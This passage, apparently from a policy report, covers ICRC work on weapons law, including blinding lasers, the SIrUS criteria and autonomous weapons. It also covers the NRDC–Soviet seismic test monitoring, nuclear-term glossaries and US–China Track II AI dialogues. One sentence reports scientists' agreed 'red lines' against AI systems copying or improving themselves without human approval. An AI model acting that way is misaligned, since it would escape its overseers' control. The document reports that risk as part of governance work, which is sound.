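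The inspectors could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem". The barrier could show only that an object had some properties of a warhead, and the supporting documents came from the host. The problem is worse for a country without nuclear weapons, which has no warhead for comparison and may not lawfully learn what one looks like inside. The Trilateral Initiative had avoided the problem by not trying to establish whether items were warheads.

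Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a non-nuclear state could help track a warhead through dismantling, but that its role in identifying the warhead was unclear. The participants still thought that including such states would be vital for the rest of the world to trust the result.

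## The Red Cross and the legal limits on new weapons

The ICRC works on the law of weapons rather than on measurement. It argues about which weapons existing rules forbid and which need a new rule. Since 1989 it has had one clear success, on blinding lasers, and has made several proposals that the main military powers would not accept.

### Mandate and methods

When the ICRC visits prisoners of war or interned civilians, the Geneva Conventions give it the right to interview them without witnesses. In a civil war, it may offer its services, but the parties may refuse them. The Conventions contain little about weapons, and the ICRC's role in that area comes mainly from the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments and Red Cross societies adopted together in 1986. Under the statutes, the ICRC is to spread knowledge of the law of war and "prepare any development"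 of it. It can draft rules, but it attends treaty talks as an observer without a vote.

ICRC delegates who inspect a prison report their findings only to the authorities responsible for it. The ICRC reserves the right to speak out if serious abuses continue and private appeals fail, but it seldom does. In 2004, when the *Wall Street Journal* published a leaked ICRC report on the abuse of detainees in Iraq, the ICRC objected to the leak. The rules of the International Criminal Court allow the ICRC to keep its staff and information out of trials. A government that admits ICRC delegates therefore runs less risk than one that admits IAEA inspectors, whose findings go to a board of other governments. However, this confidentiality means outsiders can rarely tell whether the private appeals worked.

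The ICRC is much more open in its work on weapons. It invites military officers, government lawyers, engineers and doctors to expert meetings, where nobody votes and participants can speak without committing their governments. The ICRC then publishes a report under its own name and may later offer draft wording, which governments can adopt, change or ignore.

### Blinding lasers

By the late 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several were developing lasers to attack enemy sights or eyes. Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991.

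The medical case began with how the eye works. In the dark a pupil opens to about 7 mm, and the eye can focus laser light onto a spot on the retina about 0.02 mm across. That makes the light more intense by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{7}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 120{,}000$$

A beam too weak to burn skin can destroy part of the retina. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, wrote that doctors could not successfully treat this injury even in the best hospitals (Coupland (1998), in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*).

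The legal case against blinding lasers rested on an old rule against weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Critics asked what an army gained by making blindness permanent, since a soldier dazzled for ten minutes is already out of the fight. The US Army's lawyers had concluded in 1988 that lasers could lawfully be used against soldiers. Their side argued that an army may shoot an enemy soldier dead, and that most people would rather be blind than dead. But most people hit by bullets survive, and many of them recover, whereas a laser designed to blind would permanently disable nearly everyone it hit in the eyes.

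In September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The following month a conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols set rules for particular weapons. Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed", as one of their combat functions, to cause permanent blindness. It defines blindness as irreversible loss of vision to worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what a normal eye can read at 200.

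The ban is narrow. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, so it does not cover a soldier looking through binoculars. It also allows lasers that dazzle temporarily and does not apply to blindness caused incidentally by an attack on enemy optics. States may still develop and stockpile the banned weapons, and no inspectors check whether they do. The ICRC had wanted a wider ban on deliberate blinding as a method of warfare.

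These gaps probably helped the protocol to pass, because they let armies keep their rangefinders and anti-sensor lasers. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts the protocol among the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament because states prohibited the weapon before anyone developed it or used it in battle. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for use against eyes at arms fairs in 1995, and the US Army had its own programme, which it cancelled that October. But no army had come to depend on such weapons. China joined the protocol in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

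### Measuring unnecessary suffering

After the laser protocol, the ICRC tried to replace case-by-case argument with a general test. The SIrUS project, whose name comes from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", grew out of a medical symposium in 1996. Coupland and the other experts wanted to judge weapons by what they do to the body, because designers can get around a rule about technology. Governments banned the soft-tipped dum-dum bullet in 1899 because it caused large wounds, but a permitted bullet fired at a higher speed may cause similar wounds.

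The project drew on military medical literature and an ICRC database of 26,636 war-wounded patients to establish what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do. It proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if, because of its design, it foreseeably has any one of these effects:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% of those who reach hospital;
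- grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification;
- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Every weapon that governments had already banned met at least one criterion. In 1998, the World Medical Association urged its members to support the project.

Governments were less impressed, and American military lawyers objected that the legal rule weighs suffering against military need, while the criteria measured only suffering. They also doubted that hospital records, which included many civilians, could set a standard for battlefield weapons. The first criterion also did not account for how much harm a weapon did. Coupland wrote that it would cover a weapon designed to calm or confuse people, although most soldiers would prefer that to a bullet.

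The thresholds were also close to the results for weapons that every army uses. Of 2,706 bullet patients who reached an ICRC hospital within a day, 124 died, or 4.6%. Twelve more deaths would have put ordinary bullets over the 5% limit, and the sampling error alone is about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. The same rifle could also meet the limit in one war and exceed it in another, because deaths in hospital depend on the surgeons and the blood supply as well as on the weapon.

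The ICRC retreated in stages. In 1999 it asked states only to check whether a new weapon would cause such effects, weigh them against its military usefulness, and consider whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. In January 2001 it put the project to experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists the experts. They did not broadly accept the proposals, as Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002) acknowledge in *New wars, new weapons?*, and the ICRC withdrew the criteria.

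The experts did agree that legal reviews are important. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. In December 2001 the CCW's members urged all states to carry out such reviews, and the ICRC later published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. Governments thus accepted a duty to review new weapons but kept the right to decide for themselves whether those weapons are lawful. One state's review does not bind any other, and few states publish theirs.

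### The dispute over customary law

In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary humanitarian law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Governments had asked for it at a Red Cross conference ten years earlier. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The study identified 161 rules, many of them close to those in Additional Protocol I, which the United States had declined to ratify. If the study was right, the United States was still bound by much of what that treaty required.

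The chief lawyers of the State Department and the Pentagon, John Bellinger and William Haynes, sent the ICRC their objections to its study in November 2006. They thought that the study often cited too little state practice to support its rules, and that it relied too heavily on military manuals and official statements and not enough on what armies did in combat. They also thought it gave too much weight to statements by non-governmental bodies and the ICRC itself, and too little to the practice of the states with the most experience of war. Finally, they objected that it treated practice as proof that states believed customary law required it, when a state might have told its soldiers to do something because it was sensible policy or because a treaty required it.

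The two lawyers tested these objections on four rules, including Rule 78, which forbids the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode inside the human body. They argued that states had used some exploding bullets against people, and that the rule was broader than the law.

Jean-Marie Henckaerts, an ICRC lawyer who had co-written the study, replied in 2007. He argued that manuals and official statements are themselves acts of a state, and that counting only conduct in battle would let violations change the law. He said that statements by non-governmental groups had not determined any rule. The study had considered the practice of experienced states, he wrote, but every country has a stake in the rules because it may find itself at war. He added that practice that is widespread and consistent enough usually shows the legal belief as well.

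Henckaerts had the stronger argument about violations, since a rule against torture does not lapse because armies torture. The Americans had a stronger case when they questioned the ICRC's use of its own statements as evidence, because an interpreter that cites itself gives a sceptical government an easy reason to reject its conclusions. The dispute has never been settled, and the ICRC still cites Rule 78 as existing law in its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons.

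### Two bans and a set of limits

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. That March the ICRC brought together experts from 21 states, including the United States, China and Russia, and it held a second meeting in 2016. The meetings drew attention to what the ICRC calls the critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to choose the target raises fewer legal problems than a simple mine that explodes when a vehicle passes.

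In a 2019 paper for the Geneva expert group, the ICRC also drew on civilian industry, pointing out that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already require predictable behaviour and a way for people to intervene (ICRC, 2019). The ICRC had been urging governments to agree on limits since 2015, but had not said whether these should be binding.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. It would limit other autonomous weapons' targets, how long and over how large an area they operate, and their use near civilians. It would also require that people be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off.

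The reasoning is that someone who launches an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. The user chooses a general description of a target, such as a radar signature, and the weapon strikes whatever matches it. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. This may be feasible when the targets are warships at sea, but it is much harder when they are people, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains legal protection at once, and a sensor may not detect the change.

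Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that machines could comply with the law better than frightened or tired soldiers. The ICRC objects that humans apply the law in either case, so the comparison should be between humans who select their targets and humans who let a weapon select them. This is a good answer to the idea that responsibility can pass to a machine, but it does not show which choice would kill fewer civilians. The United States has long argued that autonomous functions can reduce civilian deaths. The effect probably depends on the weapon and the setting.

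The position carried weight with many governments. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to "take their cues from the ICRC". The campaign group Article 36 thought the position's structure, two bans plus regulation, mattered as much as the call for new law (*ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*). A Red Cross workshop report by the Council of Delegates (2022) recorded significant support among states and experts.

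Some of the ICRC's language also appeared in the Geneva texts. In 2023 the expert group, which works by consensus, agreed that states should where necessary limit the types of target a system can engage and the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of its operation. The ICRC had used almost the same words in 2021. The later working draft kept similar limits but did not include a general ban on targeting people. It is hard to tell how much the ICRC influenced these texts, because the United States and several allies had proposed similar limits in their own paper. They presented the limits as ways to comply with existing law, which may be why they could accept them.

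### One munition under three definitions

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, which is nearly the same as the Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, does not ban any class of them, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", legal review, testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials.

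China's approach is closer to the ICRC's in structure. In 2018 China called for a ban on the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Since 2022 it has proposed that states ban "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones, but few real weapons would meet all five of its conditions for a ban. An acceptable system must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time.

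Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives onto a target. It searches a 20 by 20 km area for two hours and attacks any air-defence radar whose signal matches one on a stored list. The crew chooses the area and the list, but not the individual radar, and cannot recall the munition. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, works roughly this way.

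This munition is autonomous by the American definition. It would be only semi-autonomous if the crew had chosen a particular radar and timed the launch so that the munition was unlikely to find any other. The ICRC makes a similar distinction. The munition fits neither of the classes in China's scheme, "unacceptable" and "acceptable". It falls outside the first because it attacks only listed radars and does not learn, and outside the second because nobody can suspend it.

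Small changes to the design move it between categories:

| Version of the munition | United States | China | ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts listed radars, no recall | Autonomous, allowed if it passes review | Neither unacceptable nor acceptable | Autonomous, allowed within limits if it can destroy or disable itself |
| Hunts listed radars, crew can recall it | Autonomous, allowed if it passes review | Acceptable if used lawfully | Autonomous, allowed within limits |
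| Hunts people carrying rifles, crew can recall it | Autonomous, allowed if it passes review | Not unacceptable | Banned |
| Changes its own target list in flight, no recall | Autonomous, allowed if it passes review | Unacceptable only if it also meets the other conditions | Banned as unpredictable |

The United States agrees with the ICRC on what an autonomous weapon is, but not on whether to ban any. China and the ICRC both think states should ban some autonomous weapons, though they disagree about which. A common glossary would remove only part of the difficulty. If Washington and Beijing agreed to prohibit "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without listing examples, each could keep building the munition in the third row and believe it was complying.

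### Geneva, November 2026

The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In August 2026, the ICRC published a working paper with elements for a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the expert group's final report, adopted in September, as already heavily diluted. The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations.

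A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. Løvold describes how the United States and Russia weakened the text over the last two days. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in brackets. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

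At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", the structure the ICRC had recommended since 2021. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force remain undecided.

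Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the law professor Andreas Ziegler also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the text. Two days before the conference ended, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. That principle alone would not require either country to give up any particular weapon.

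The laser protocol passed under the same consensus rule in 1995, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. What the ICRC was asking governments to give up matters more. Blinding lasers were a minor weapon that the Pentagon had just renounced, and the ban still allowed other military lasers. But armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, and are investing heavily in more. SIrUS met resistance for a related reason. Its criteria might have ruled out weapons already in service, and would have taken the final judgement away from governments.

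Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The ICRC says the mine treaty has vastly reduced the number of victims, but concedes that military powers are reluctant to give up such mines before their potential adversaries do. The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated the same way would probably begin without them.

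## Scientific academies between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

Unlike the ICRC, a national academy of sciences belongs to one of the two countries involved and needs a partner from the other. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let a private American group put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Twenty years later, the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese weapons scientists began a shared glossary of nuclear terms.

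### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were observing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the US Senate had never approved. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and cited the difficulty of verification as a reason not to negotiate a complete ban. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in the summer of 1985 and said that verification would be no obstacle.

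On 22 May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The idea came from Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who later criticised the IAEA's significant quantities. Cochran recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet academy, had government approval for the basic idea within six days. Velikhov and NRDC's chairman signed the agreement on 28 May.

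NRDC had a month to get started. It raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in just over a week. Seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California reached Moscow on 4 July. Five days later they and their Soviet colleagues opened the first station, at Karkaralinsk. By the end of August two more were running, and the three formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, each about 200 km away. The first instruments were portable and mostly on loan from Scripps. In 1987 the teams installed better ones in granite boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise.

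The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted on closing the stations during its own tests. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test to have the instruments sealed, and returned the day after. Getting the scientists back to restart them took so long that the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran thought the project could tolerate this if the delays shortened, because its main purpose was to show that seismologists could detect secret tests. The closures also gave NRDC advance notice of tests that Moscow had never announced before.

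In September 1987, according to Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, fourteen Americans travelled to the region and fired three large chemical charges with their Soviet counterparts. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018), a Russian history of the project, gives the charges' size as 10 and 20 tonnes and places one of them on the test site itself. Two minutes before one scheduled explosion, the recorder's pen began to move, and many people thought the charge had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego quickly recognised the signal as a distant earthquake.

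The stations recorded all the charges clearly. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three stations at this distance could detect explosions of about 10 tonnes, or one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty limit, and locate them to within 3 to 5 km. Monitoring a known site was easier than policing a whole country. Cochran cites an estimate that verifying a one-kiloton limit throughout the Soviet Union would take 40 stations, 25 of them on Soviet territory.

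### Why legal tests looked too large

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit arose from the same difference in rock that would have made the 1960 magnitude limit unequal. Heat deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves. American analysts converted magnitude to yield with a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, so they overestimated the yields of Soviet tests.

The later formulas for the two sites show how large the error could be. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of

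$$m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} 150 \approx 6.08$$

Anyone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get a yield of

$$Y = 10^{(m-3.92)/0.81} \approx 470 \text{ kilotons}$$

American officials knew about this bias. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine report that the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted the need for a correction in 1977, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. In the example above, half a correction would still make a legal test look like one of about 265 kilotons. (The constants the government actually used were secret.)

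The stations in Kazakhstan had to close during Soviet tests, but they could still help to settle the correction by recording American tests. A wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as travelling the other way. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could work out the loss from the recordings and apply it to the signals of Soviet tests. By April 1987 Cochran could report that a preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

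Stations inside the country also reduce random error. The standard method used one type of wave and was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Nearby stations can measure other types of wave as well. If $Z$ independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Three methods with a factor of two each therefore give a factor of about 1.5.

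In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The project was only partly responsible for this conclusion. Amramina and Pilipenko learned from interviews with seismologists who had taken part that specialists had already known most of the results, including the difference in the rock. They think the project's main achievement was a public demonstration, which left politicians less room to exploit the uncertainty.

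### Washington's response

In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC described itself as an "honest broker" and expressed interest in handing the project over to the US government. Some administration officials quietly helped, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public.

When Soviet seismologists sought visas to choose sites for the stations around the Nevada test site, the US administration required them first to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring system that Washington preferred. Moscow refused. The seismologists were allowed seven days in the country and chose the sites from maps, slides and rock samples while working in California. The full system in Nevada did not begin operating until early 1988.

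CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The host must announce the test and let foreigners drill beside it, so CORRTEX cannot detect a secret explosion. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to put off a complete test ban. Paine worked for NRDC, but they also quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post and opposed a ban. Gaffney wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow further restrictions on testing saw the system's limitations as "virtues".

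NRDC was hardly neutral. One of its stated aims was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and it briefed members of Congress during the project. It claimed some credit when the House of Representatives voted on 8 August 1986 to cut off funds for all but the smallest tests for a year, a measure that Congress later dropped. The first station was only a month old at the time and had produced little data, so if the project influenced the vote, it was probably because Moscow had let the Americans in.

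### Influence or mere sequence

Official agreements followed quickly. In April 1988 IRIS, an American university consortium, and the US Geological Survey began a joint seismic programme with the Soviet academy, with US government funding for the American side. Later that year each superpower measured a nuclear test at the other's site. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings of the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet news agency gave the seismic result as 140. CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30%, so the readings did not prove a violation, but they showed that a legal test can look like one. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and in September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty.

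The project's influence is easiest to see in the network of stations. IRIS negotiated its programme after seeing that the Soviet Union would now accept foreign instruments. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990), Cochran explains that NRDC and the academy agreed in June 1987 to move the Kazakhstan stations and add two more. The new sites included Arti and Obninsk. The 1990 rules allowed the United States to measure Soviet tests from Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk, the first two of which came from the private project.

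There is less evidence that the project changed what governments wanted. In 1979 the Soviet Union had already accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, but Washington withdrew it after the invasion of Afghanistan. In August 1986 Moscow also offered to share waveforms in the intergovernmental seismic group, which suggests that Gorbachev's policy was behind both this offer and the approval of the project. The new rules gave Washington the right to use CORRTEX, despite the objections of NRDC and many seismologists. A Soviet official told Paine that Moscow had accepted this to avoid offending the Americans during talks on missiles and conventional forces. The project probably helped governments build a monitoring network sooner, but it did not lead to a test ban.

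### An academy under party orders

On 9 July 1986, the day the Karkaralinsk station opened, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the project. The *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and required the academy to assemble a team within a group that included other government departments. It also required all foreign specialists to go through the academy. The committee ordered its propaganda department to publicise the project through a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and a television report from a station, featuring the American scientists.

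An academy is not neutral if the ruling party chooses its project leader and publicity. The Soviet state also controlled what its scientists could read. Amramina and Pilipenko recall that censors cut articles about alleged Soviet violations out of Western journals, even those that argued the Soviet Union was innocent. The academy would very probably not have announced that Moscow had broken the limit, but the project never tested this because the data supported Moscow.

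The academy was useful arguably because it had access to the people who made decisions. No independent group of Soviet scientists could have put American instruments near a weapons test site. The defence ministry and the ministry that built the bombs both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, but their heads were among the six officials whose memo the Central Committee accepted. NRDC, which could publish whatever it liked, could not get its Soviet colleagues into Nevada. The academy's access was still useful in 1989, when it and NRDC ran an experiment near Yalta to see whether radiation detectors could find nuclear warheads on ships.

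This reply is convincing about access, but it does not show that the academy could be trusted as a judge. Outsiders had reason to believe the results because Americans had supplied the first instruments, helped run each station and analysed the recordings themselves. The publicity plan does not discredit the measurements, since NRDC also ran a media campaign, with national television coverage and speaking tours.

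### A glossary by weapons scientists

By 2008 the American academy's Committee on International Security and Arms Control had been meeting with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control for almost twenty years. According to the preface to their joint glossary, the two groups often interpreted the same terms differently, even with good interpreters. They took up the idea of a glossary in April 2006. The Chinese group drew up a first list of terms, and the two teams revised it by email and at meetings in Beijing, finishing the text in November 2007.

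The teams sorted about 1,000 terms into three categories. Most had an obvious equivalent in the other language, so the teams paired the two. For terms with one meaning in one language but several possible translations in the other, they wrote a common definition. Other terms had several meanings even within one language, and the glossary lists them separately. For definitions, the teams preferred international documents, then government documents, then other reputable sources. The National Academies also wanted each side to understand the other's usage where no common meaning was possible.

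Six Americans and ten Chinese reviewed the draft. The Chinese reviewers included researchers from the defence ministry and the army's weapons department, and a researcher from the weapons department oversaw the Chinese review. Like the Soviet academy, the Chinese group was close to the officials who needed to understand the result.

One of the hardest terms to define was "assassin's mace", or *shashoujian*. American analysts used it for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, especially in a war over Taiwan. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reports that the Chinese team dismissed the term as American jargon, but gave way when it learned that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The agreed definition covers a metal throwing weapon and a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment, but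 leaves out the strategy that had worried the Americans. Even "nuclear weapon" needed four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government.

Translation alone cannot fix some of the differences. American strategists distinguish deterrence, which stops an opponent from acting, from compellence, which forces an opponent to act. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015) explains that *weishe*, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", means coercion. Li gives the example of a country that launches a conventional attack and then relies on its nuclear weapons to discourage a counterattack. The nuclear threat looks like deterrence, but the whole operation is compellence. Chinese strategists doubt that anyone can separate the two in such conflicts.

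The term "arms race" causes a more practical problem. Li writes that when China promises not to engage in one, it means that it will not build a large arsenal to dominate the world. China could still build more missiles without breaking this promise if American defences threatened its ability to retaliate, but an American who took the promise as a limit on numbers would think China had broken it.

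The main evidence of official interest in the 2008 glossary is the National Academies' statement that it led to the five nuclear powers' glossary of 2015. That is plausible, but the foreword to the 2015 glossary's second edition traces the work to a group the governments set up in 2011 and does not mention the academies. It is also unclear whether negotiators ever consulted the 2008 text.

### The five powers' version

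The nuclear powers had divided several confidence-building tasks among themselves. BASIC (2018), a British think tank, records that Britain led on verifying disarmament, France on a common format for reporting, and China on the glossary. The glossary probably suited Beijing because China could lead the work without revealing anything about its weapons, and Beijing has long thought that a small arsenal needs secrecy.

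The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) adds 60 terms in Chinese, English, French and Russian to the first edition, which China submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2015. Governments approved the second edition by consensus. According to its foreword, it has no legal status, does not change the meaning of any term in an agreement, and does not commit any country to a position in future talks.

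Most of the glossary's entries are technical, such as "detonator" and "high explosive". The section on strategic policy has only three, one of which defines "de-target" as not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime. In 2016 Li pointed out that the first edition omitted the general terms on which Chinese and American thinking differed most, including "deterrence" and "arms race". The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports that he and Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US arms control official, still considered the work necessary, although some critics called it a distraction. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, first proposed talks among the five powers. Writing for the European Leadership Network (2020), he acknowledged their agreed definitions but called the group "a cartel" because it had made so little progress on disarmament.

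The academies could print competing definitions side by side because neither government had to endorse them. The five governments needed consensus, so their glossary has more authority but covers fewer disputed terms. If Washington and Beijing compiled an official AI glossary by consensus, they might agree on "training run" and leave out "serious incident".

Neither nuclear glossary ended the argument over deterrence. *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach to nuclear deterrence* (South China Morning Post, 2024) quoted a Chinese view that years of unofficial dialogue had made the two sides realise they did not even agree on what "deterrence" meant. The National Academies and the same Chinese group are now preparing an English–Chinese glossary of cybersecurity, modelled on the 2008 nuclear glossary.

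## Unofficial go-betweens in US–China AI dialogue

Think tanks, a university centre and private mediators do most of the unofficial work on AI. They kept meeting between May 2024 and September 2026, while the US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI. Scientific academies did much of the unofficial work on nuclear terms and test monitoring.

### Who convenes the talks

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Brookings proposed the talks in July 2019 to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who headed CISS, participants said in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*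 (2025). Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, later led the American team. Brookings names the funders as the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire.

For the first few years, the teams published nothing about the talks. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos were among the most useful parts of it, because a country that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to cut corners itself. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote game scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident and the players could not tell which country the system belonged to. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

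The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva, gets much of its money from European governments. Over two years it brought together American and Chinese academics and former officials, along with others from Europe and Latin America, to draft a code of conduct for military AI. Some participants had backgrounds in intelligence or weapons design. The draft is not binding, but drafting it tested whether people from the most advanced countries could agree on any limits. In 2024 and 2025 the centre and Tsinghua's CISS also ran four meetings of Chinese and European experts, summarised in CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

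Another mediator, the Shaikh Group, which works mostly on conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, led two secret meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. *Il Sole 24 Ore*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met people from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions, and that governments knew about the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to *Asia Business Daily*. The Western participants could therefore change how their own companies tested models, while the Chinese participants could at best advise the companies that built China's models.

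The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together senior computer scientists. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

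Business has a larger role in the talks that produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The committee, a New York non-profit, holds the talks with the China-U.S. Green Fund, and AI is one of several topics. In October 2025 the two delegations agreed on a single text asking both governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It also proposed that leading laboratories and safety experts hold their own dialogue on loss of control, protected from pressures in the wider relationship.

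### One glossary in two lists

By September 2023 the Brookings and CISS teams had a working group on terminology. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that the five nuclear powers' glossary had encouraged them to try. The teams produced two lists, and neither had to accept the other's definitions, although Forrest called the result a "common glossary" in the webinar and China Daily called it "shared". Brookings published the first American terms in August 2024, and CISS published a Chinese list. At Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American experts added one more term in January 2026.

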